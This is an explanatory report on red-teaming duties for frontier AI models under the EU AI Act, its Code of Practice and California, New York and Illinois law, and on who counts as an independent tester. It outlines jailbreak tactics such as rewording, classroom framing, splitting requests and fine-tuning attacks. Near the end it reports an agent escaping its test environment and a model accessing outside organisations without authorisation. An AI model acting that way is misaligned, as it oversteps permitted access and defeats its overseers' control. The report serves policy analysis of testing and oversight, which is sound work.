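# Red-teaming duties for systemic-risk AI models and who counts as an independent tester

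## What red teaming is and what a tester can be independent of

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI models, testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. For instance, a tester might try to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, which its developer has trained it to refuse to do. AI companies started doing this voluntarily, and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act now requires it for the most capable models. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. It covers systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models that EU law treats as capable of large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

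Deciding who should do the attacking is harder. A company's own staff know the model and can look at everything, but they work for the business that wants to release it. Outsiders have less of this conflict of interest, but they see only what the company shows them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off and adds that when companies give outsiders access, they use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Two testers who both call themselves independent may therefore work under very different conditions.

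### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had teams probe classified systems as an attacker would. By the 1990s, organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to test their own systems in much the same way.

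Red teaming came to AI later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how criminals and states might exploit AI, described a red team as security experts "and/or members of the organization" who plan and carry out attacks on that organisation's systems and practices, and suggested that AI would benefit from the same treatment. Under that definition, the attackers can be insiders. The 2023 US executive order on AI also left open whether testers had to be outsiders. It defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's flaws and weak points, in many cases together with the developer (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024). The order is no longer in force, and according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), what counts as AI red teaming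 "remains fuzzy".

Majumdar and his co-authors think red teaming narrowed as it moved from the military to AI companies. Military red teams questioned whole plans, including whether to go ahead, while AI companies mostly probe a finished model for bad outputs and pay little attention to the product around it or the organisation behind it. Their description seems fair. It means that a rule requiring adversarial testing of a model, another name for red teaming, does not by itself make anyone question whether to build or release it.

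### What a tester does

Benchmarking and red teaming are both kinds of model evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so anyone can rerun it and compare models. A red teamer builds each attempt on the model's last answer. Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's practice, find outside testers particularly useful when no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody knows the new system well enough to say what a benchmark should measure.

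OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that during testing GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, in rare cases answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Someone writing a benchmark in advance would probably not have thought to test for that. Once OpenAI knew of the problem, it built a filter that compares the model's speech with the approved voices, and measured how well the filter worked. Developers often build benchmarks from what red teamers find. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more prompts like the ones red teamers had written, which gave it a test it could easily rerun.

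A session usually starts with the company telling the tester what the model can do, which safeguards are in place and which risks it most wants explored, though instructions for exploratory work may be as loose as "try what you like". The tester then works through the consumer app, a programming interface that allows automated attempts, or a special platform that shows several answers side by side. If the subject is hacking and the model refuses a plain request, the tester rewords it, presents it as a classroom exercise, breaks it into harmless-looking steps, switches language, or spreads it over a long conversation. If the model does answer, the tester needs to know the field well enough to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it would help an attacker who could not have found it elsewhere. Finally, the tester records the exact prompts and answers, the type of harm, and a severity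 rating with the reasons for it.

The company, not the tester, then decides whether a finding counts as a problem. At OpenAI, staff decide whether it breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

### Safeguards off, safeguards on

A refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, has it but declines to share it, or was shielded by a separate filter that caught the request first. A more skilled tester might also have succeeded. Red teaming therefore has two aims that need different set-ups.

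To measure what a model can do, the tester needs the safeguards off. That usually means a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and ideally no filters on inputs or outputs. Testing whether the safeguards work requires a version with them on, as close as possible to what the public will get. This second test becomes the important one if the first shows that the model has a dangerous capability, since a broken safeguard matters little for a particular danger if the model lacks the capability to cause it.

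Both set-ups have problems. Ahmad and colleagues note that a model snapshot from before the later stages of training is awkward to use and tends to show less than the model's full ability, so testing an early version can make a model look safer than it is. Making a special version for testers takes engineering work. Only the released product has all its protections running, including the monitoring of users, but by then users already have access to it.

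### Three kinds of access

The depth of a tester's access is a separate choice from whether the safeguards are on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three kinds in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

With black-box access, the tester can only send requests and read the outputs, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Access to a helpful-only model is still black-box if this is all the tester can do with it. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or lets the tester train the model further on data they choose. White-box access gives the tester the model's full internals, including the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and the gradients (which show how changing the model would change its behaviour),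 and lets them train the model further towards any objective. A company can offer much of this through an interface on its own servers, without handing over the model itself.

Deeper access helps testers because they can try only a small fraction of possible prompts. Word probabilities let them estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear, and further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Such testing also creates risks for the company. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a leaked list of working attacks would help the people the testing is meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and confidentiality terms can probably keep these risks manageable, and they point to other industries that share sensitive material with outside reviewers.

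Access also means time and background information. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers can rarely design new tests or rerun ones that failed, so they tend to find the obvious problems. Testers might receive the company's full internal test reports or only a yes-or-no assurance about them.

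### First, second and third party

The AI field classifies testers by how independent they are of the provider. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent) evaluation. First-party testers are the provider's own staff, second-party testers are people the provider hires and directs, and third-party testers reach their own conclusions. "External tester" covers anyone outside the provider, independent or not.

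Product testing has used the same terms for longer, but with different meanings. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, a second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, while an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, notes that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, even though the pay may rule out calling the work external oversight. The same hired specialist can therefore be a first, second or third party, depending on the definition used.

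The ISO/IEC standard draws a more useful distinction between independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A tester can be independent without being impartial. For example, a testing firm whose contract fully protects its conclusions may still hope for next year's contract, and a professor with no ties to the company may have spent a decade arguing that its products are dangerous. Most arguments about who counts as an independent tester involve both independence and impartiality, which is one reason they get muddled.

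### Five questions

It helps to ask about particular powers instead of labels.

- Who chooses the tester? A company that chooses can favour evaluators with a record of mild reports. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping around in this way.
- Who pays? Fees are the obvious case, but early access has a value of its own. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red teamers with research or business interests may get a head start on everyone else.
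- What may the tester see, and for how long? A tester with complete freedom to speak and one week of black-box access may have little to speak about.
- Who decides what is published? Many contracts could reasonably include a redaction right, a power for the company to remove information from the report, since a working attack or a biological recipe shouldn't appear in public. The difficulty is deciding who judges whether a passage is dangerous or merely embarrassing.
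- Who can end the work? A company that can cut off access whenever it likes has a hold over the tester even if it never uses it.

In a hypothetical case, a charitable foundation pays a university group to test whether a company's new model can assist cyberattacks. The company chose the group from several applicants. It gives the group black-box access to a helpful-only version for six working days and can withdraw that access at any time without giving a reason. The group may publish its conclusions in its own words, and the company may remove only instructions that an attacker could use. The group has strong independence in payment and publication, but little in how it was chosen or in when its work ends. Its access is only partly adequate, because it has the right version of the model but too little time with it.

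We would not learn much about this group by counting passes and fails, because the answers affect each other. If the company cuts off access on the fourth day, the group can at least use its right to publish to tell people. But if the group gets its full six days and finds nothing, its freedom to publish does little to make that result more convincing.

### The first promises and the first networks

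In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to internal and external red teaming for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The red teaming is meant to focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, models that copy themselves, and harms to society such as discrimination. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that this was the first time all seven had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

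The companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts", but the text of the commitments never defines "independent". It lets the companies choose the experts, set their pay and decide what access they get. The companies were to publish results of adversarial testing in their own reports. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies also promised prizes or bounties for people who report weaknesses after release, which allowed for testers they had not picked.

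Sixteen companies signed a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MLex (2025) reported that four more had signed by the following February, including Nvidia and two Chinese developers. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) again includes internal and external red teaming, this time for "severe and novel threats". It goes further than the 2023 promises only in requiring companies to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. It is hardly firmer about outside involvement. Companies should consider the results of independent third-party evaluators "as appropriate", and should explain how, "if at all", outside parties take part in assessing the risks. A company could meet that last promise by explaining that outside parties take no part, though it would still have to include some external red teaming.

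OpenAI had been inviting outside experts to attack its models since DALL-E 2 in 2022, and in 2023 it made this a regular program. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, an open call for applications, sought experts in fields from chemistry to child safety. OpenAI would select the members and decide whom to call on for each project. Members might work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI would pay them for their time and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Applicants were to have no conflicts of interest.

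OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives GPT-4o as its example of this sort of testing. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages, worked on the model from March to June 2024. Ten started with early versions still in development. Thirty then tested versions with the first safeguards, 65 tested later release candidates, and in the final phase 65 used the phone app as customers would. The testing therefore covered versions with almost no safeguards through to versions with all of them. Its breadth is the best argument for it, because few companies employ people who can judge a spoken answer in 45 languages.

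Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the purposes of outside red teaming, because outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but the terms of OpenAI's network make it hard to call its testers independent. OpenAI chose the testers, paid them, decided which version of a model they saw, controlled the confidentiality of the work, and published the findings mostly in its own system cards and blog posts. The call for applications does not specify who could end a project early, but it tells members not to expect a place on every project. By the AI field's usual definitions this is second-party testing, and OpenAI's own descriptions come close to describing it that way. The call for applications presents the network as a complement to third-party audits, meaning outside checks of a company against a stated standard. The 2025 report to the G7 lists the network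 separately from the US and British government institutes and from METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and which the report calls "independent third party labs".

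## What EU law requires and whom its Code of Practice calls independent

The promises of 2023 and 2024 left companies to decide what outside testing meant. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that skips testing, but the Act doesn't require the provider to bring in anyone from outside. That requirement comes from a Code of Practice, which companies may decline to sign.

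### What the Act requires

Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The evaluation must follow standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. A provider therefore breaks the law if it skips red teaming or fails to document it.

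Article 55 doesn't specify who must do the testing. Recital 114, one of the explanatory notes that come before the articles of an EU law, mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and this one allows either kind of testing. Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, calls for a description of "internal and/or external adversarial testing" "where applicable". That qualifier doesn't make the testing optional, because a list of documents can't cancel a duty in Article 55. It may be there because the same item also covers changes to the model, such as fine-tuning.

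The Act requires testing but lets providers choose whether to use outside testers. Article 55 uses "state of the art" to describe protocols and tools, not the people who do the testing, so the phrase seems a weak basis for arguing that providers must hire outside testers once leading companies routinely do.

### How the Code made outsiders the default

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. The Commission published a code in July 2025. The relevant part is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, outside experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. According to the chapter, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

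The duty to use outsiders changed as the Code was drafted. The first draft, in November 2024, called for sufficient independent expert testing before release and suggested the AI Office or third-party evaluators as testers, but did not define "sufficient". By the third draft, in March 2025, there was a separate commitment on outside assessment of a model's systemic risks, including model evaluations. The final text keeps outside testing as the default but narrows it to model evaluations and moves it to an appendix. An outside evaluator can therefore report that a model helps with cyberattacks, but has no assigned role in judging whether the company's plan for dealing with that is good enough, whereas an outsider assessing systemic risk could question the company's whole case for releasing the model. The final text is fairly specific, however, about the evaluators' access, time and qualifications.

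In their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face these obligations. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the law's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to revise the threshold. If the Commission doesn't, many more companies will need outside evaluators than the drafters planned for.

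### What a signatory does before release

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The Code lists red teaming as one evaluation method, alongside question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (removing the restrictions through further training). The more a signatory relies on a safeguard, the more thorough the testing must be. If a provider accepts that its model could help someone make a pathogen but argues that a filter will block the requests, its argument depends entirely on the filter, so it must test the filter especially thoroughly.

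Appendix 3.4 sets out what an evaluation team needs. Its members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. A doctorate or recognised publications can show this, as can three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used evaluation. The team must also get:

- adequate access to the model, which may include its activations, gradients and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards
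- background information, such as relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to rerun tests and fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is
- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests

The Code gives 20 business days as an example under the last of these, not as a minimum. A provider that allows ten days can argue that the test was simple or the method familiar, but it would have to defend that to the AI Office. The access rules are also flexible. Testers get white-box access "as appropriate", and security can be a reason to limit it. The Code does not set graded levels of access, which others have since proposed.

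Appendix 3.5 also requires adequately qualified independent external evaluators to test the model, "in addition to internal model evaluations", unless one of two exemptions applies. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with evaluations and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. They get the access, information, time and resources described in Appendix 3.4, but the provider can run background checks on people who could reach the parameters of an unreleased model.

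The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A company that could read the questions could train its model to pass them, or prepare a rebuttal before the evaluators had finished. But the rule also prevents the company from watching for misuse of a helpful-only model in the usual way, so evaluators may often permit some logging.

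The provider chooses the evaluator. In its report to the AI Office, called the Model Report, the provider must explain that choice, describe the access the evaluator received, and state whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision to go ahead. The evaluator can instead describe its access to the AI Office directly. The provider does not have to follow the evaluator's advice. It must also include any available report from the evaluator, in a way that respects confidentiality agreements and leaves the evaluator in control of publishing its findings. The confidentiality agreement is the weak point, because the Code has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the provider and the evaluator about whether a passage reveals a commercial secret.

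The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code gives evaluators another opportunity to test a model once it is on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its written reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. Companies can arrange testing before release entirely in private, so the measure helps researchers they would not have thought of, although the companies still select the evaluators.

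The company also may not retaliate legally or technically against the evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or threaten anyone with their findings, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publishing would materially increase the systemic risk.

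These terms on publication are better than most testers had before, but they have gaps. The ban on retaliation appears only in the measure on released models, and Appendix 3.5 has no matching clause for testing before release. A company that ends a pre-release project early might still breach the duty to give adequate time, but the evaluator would have to argue this without a specific rule. The limit on using test data is also looser after release. The company may store and analyse the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but needs the evaluators' permission to train on their inputs or outputs.

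### Who counts as independent

All of this depends on who qualifies as "independent external", which the Code's glossary defines in a single sentence.

The glossary's definition covers "a natural or legal person", so a lone researcher can qualify as well as a firm. The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. The word "no" is strict, but the glossary doesn't define "dependence". If any payment counted, providers could never pay their evaluators, and the Code provides no other source of money. The parties are also expected to have a contract. Dependence must therefore mean more than being paid, but the text doesn't specify what share of revenue would create it or what period of past dealings to examine. Operational dependence is also unclear, because everyone who tests through a company's interface relies on its servers during the test. It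 presumably means that the evaluator couldn't carry on without the provider. Management dependence is easier to recognise, and would clearly exist if the provider could appoint or dismiss the tester's director.

The rule extends to the signatory's "subsidiaries or associates", so a company can't avoid it by paying through a subsidiary. It doesn't mention parent companies or large investors, and the glossary doesn't define "associates". The rule also doesn't cover other AI companies, so a firm whose entire income came from a rival's fees would count as independent, although it might well not be impartial.

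The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". The signatory may still influence which questions the evaluator studies, subject to the rules on adequate access and time.

The definition ends with "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". Under the glossary, "including" introduces minimum requirements rather than examples. An evaluator with only an informal assurance that nobody will interfere would therefore fail the definition, even if nobody does interfere. The rule is useful, but the text doesn't specify whose policies must be suitable or what they must contain.

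### Three invented testers

A consultancy that earns 40% of its revenue from the provider is, on any ordinary reading, financially dependent on it, since losing the client would probably mean dismissing staff. A contract that protects its conclusions wouldn't help, because the definition requires freedom from both dependence and control. This is the clearest of the three cases, and the consultancy should not count as independent. But the definition sets no revenue threshold, so this conclusion rests on the ordinary meaning of dependence. At 4% the consultancy would probably pass, and at 15% lawyers could reasonably disagree.

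It is harder to say whether a nonprofit that uses 1 million euros of free model credits counts as independent. If it uses the credits for the evaluation itself, they can hardly disqualify it, because the Code requires signatories to supply computing resources before release and free access afterwards. If it mostly uses them for its own research, they look more like a grant. The relevant factors are then the size of the credits relative to its budget, whether the company can withdraw them at will, and whether the nonprofit could do the same research with another company's model. The credits might make a group with a budget of 2 million euros dependent, but not one with a budget of 50 million. The Code mentions none of these factors, so it doesn't settle whether such a nonprofit is independent.

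The third tester is a former employee of the provider who still holds shares in it. Nothing in the definition excludes former employees or sets a waiting period. The shares give this person a financial interest in a mild report, but that isn't obviously the same as dependence. Someone with most of their savings in the company arguably depends on it, while someone with a few hundred euros in it doesn't. The case for dependence is stronger if the company is unlisted and controls when shareholders may sell. The clause on conflicts of interest is probably the best basis for an answer. It's hard to see how a policy could be "suitable" if it let someone judge a product while holding a large stake in its success, so the tester would probably have to sell the shares or step aside. However, this argument relies on the clause's purpose, and the text itself doesn't settle the question.

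The definition works best at excluding testers whom the company controls or who obviously depend on it. It is less effective against softer pressures, such as the hope of another contract, and a tester can qualify even if the company chose it.

### The two exemptions

A signatory need not use outside evaluators before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The signatory judges this separately for each systemic risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

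To rely on this comparison, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Neither a known difference between the two models nor any other reasonable ground may point to a material increase in risk. The provider must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models, but to use another company's model, the provider would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the parameters.

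The provider judges whether its model meets these conditions. It must justify that judgement in the Model Report, and the AI Office can challenge it, but the provider doesn't need prior approval. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report before then. The AI Office may therefore learn that a model had no external testing only after the model is on the market.

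The reference model also does not need to have been tested by an outside evaluator. Any model that was on the market before the Code was published qualifies if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model qualifies once it has completed the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received, though not necessarily approved, its report. In principle, a provider could compare each new model with the one before it, so that several increases in risk, each too small to matter, add up to a significant one. The Code's requirements for a safety margin and purposive interpretation should discourage this, but no rule explicitly forbids it.

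The exemption makes sense because companies release many minor updates, qualified evaluators are scarce, and spending a month on a model that can do nothing new would waste their time. But it leaves a worrying amount to the company's own judgement. The finding that exempts a model also ends the duty to give evaluators free access after release, for the risk it covers, and can remove the need to publish a summary. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has up to six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

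The other exemption applies when the provider searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies those it identifies, but still fails to appoint one. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to delay the release. A call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks, so a provider that starts late is unlikely to fit both in before release.

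The text doesn't limit the reasons for failing to appoint someone. If every good evaluator turns down the job because the pay is poor or the confidentiality terms are too strict, the provider has still, on a literal reading, failed to appoint one. The AI Office could object that the provider didn't really search if it offered unreasonable terms. The provider must also explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions. This is the main safeguard against abuse, but it works only if someone at the AI Office has time to read the explanation critically.

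### When the Commission does the testing

The AI Office can also test models itself, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets it evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

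The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, provides on paper for far more access than the Code or any other voluntary arrangement. The Commission can request the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that runs it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. Access may include everything the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so evaluators will not normally get all of this.

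The Commission also chooses the expert testers, through an open call, from a standing list, under EU procurement rules, or directly from its scientific panel. The AI Office also has a contract with METR. A provider can object that an expert isn't independent or competent, but it cannot veto the choice.

The independence test for these experts is more specific than the Code's. The Commission must consider any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the provider under evaluation or any other provider. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout, and the Commission can end an appointment if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence.

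The three hypothetical testers would face closer questioning here. The consultancy's contract would count against it even if it had ended six months earlier. The nonprofit's credits could count as shared resources or as part of a contract, and the former employee would have to declare the shares. But these are only factors to weigh, and there is no automatic bar or threshold. The main improvement over the Code is that someone other than the provider weighs these factors, and that ties to rival companies count.

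The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets separate rules for members of the scientific panel. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, during which they may not be employed by any AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare interests that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. If a majority of its members agree, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. According to the European Commission, all 60 places are filled. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

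The main drawback of this route is that the experts must protect confidential information and have no right under the regulation to publish their findings. An evaluator working under Measure 3.5 of the Code has less access but can publish what they learn.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that the higher of the two applies and that providers can also be fined for misleading answers. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or order its recall. The 2026 regulation also allows it to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure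 before formal proceedings begin.

Few staff are available to exercise these powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. A team of 36 can read a few Model Reports closely, but it would struggle to also check every claim that a model is similarly safe and run in-depth evaluations.

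Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Cornelißen counts more than 30 recipients. He also reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

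Two incidents from the summer became the first serious test of the law. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, didn't name the companies but said the subjects of the office's requests included external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how models are used.

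It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would be odd if the Act covered nothing before release. The lawyers' argument is also weaker for models that were already on sale when the company tested them. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could examine a provider's outside evaluations of a released model but have trouble acting on what happened during its development.

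By early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Because no case has been completed, providers and testers have no ruling on how much a tester may depend on a provider, or on how hard a provider must search for an evaluator before giving up.

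### Companies that did not sign

Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the website Adversarial Testing, which counted 28 signatories in February 2026. All of the Code's rules on outside testing are in that chapter, so they apply to xAI just as they do to a company that signed the whole Code.

A company in Meta's position still has to test any systemic-risk model adversarially. Under Article 55 it must also show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Such a company could reasonably argue that skilled in-house red teaming is enough, because the Act doesn't require outside testers. But the Commission is likely to compare its approach with what signatories do. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its chapters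 in another way. If so, a company that stays outside the Code and uses no external testers will have to explain why its own staff were enough. It may also face an evaluation under Article 92, with experts it didn't choose.

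## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois also regulate the developers of the most capable models but, unlike the EU, do not directly require red teaming. All three states make developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. From 2028, Illinois also requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

A duty to disclose whether outsiders tested a model is weaker than a duty to test it, because a company that used no outside testers can comply by saying so. A duty to undergo an audit does bring in an outsider, but the auditor might review only documents, so a company could pass an audit every year without any outsider having tried to break its model.

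### Which developers the laws cover

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as built on one template. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In California and Illinois, smaller developers of such models must report serious incidents but need to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

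The laws address catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider and includes large-scale manipulation of people.

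| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Testing | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Much as in California | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Outsiders | Developer discloses their involvement | Disclosure on California's model, no audit | Developer discloses their involvement and hires an auditor every year |
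| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, at least for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to do so. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must include the company's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved (Mayer Brown, 2025).

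California's law doesn't set a standard for assessing or managing these risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its September analysis of the bill that developers only have to explain whether and how they do so. But a large developer must also comply with its own framework, which creates an indirect duty to test. Because that duty depends on what the framework promises, a cautious company lawyer has a good reason to promise little. For example, a developer that promises two weeks of outside red teaming for biological weapons breaks the law if it skips it, while one that promises only an automated set of questions doesn't have to do any red teaming.

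According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, a draft from that month would have required developers to disclose whether an outside tester was independent, how much access it had before release and for how long. They would also have had to disclose any limits on the assessment or on what the tester could tell the public or government officials. The final law requires them to disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which a sentence or two would probably satisfy.

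The July draft also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors from reporting catastrophic risks or violations to the Attorney General. Lawmakers later removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and the committee pointed out that red-teamers and auditors had therefore lost their protection. The Illinois act's whistleblower rules also cover only employees.

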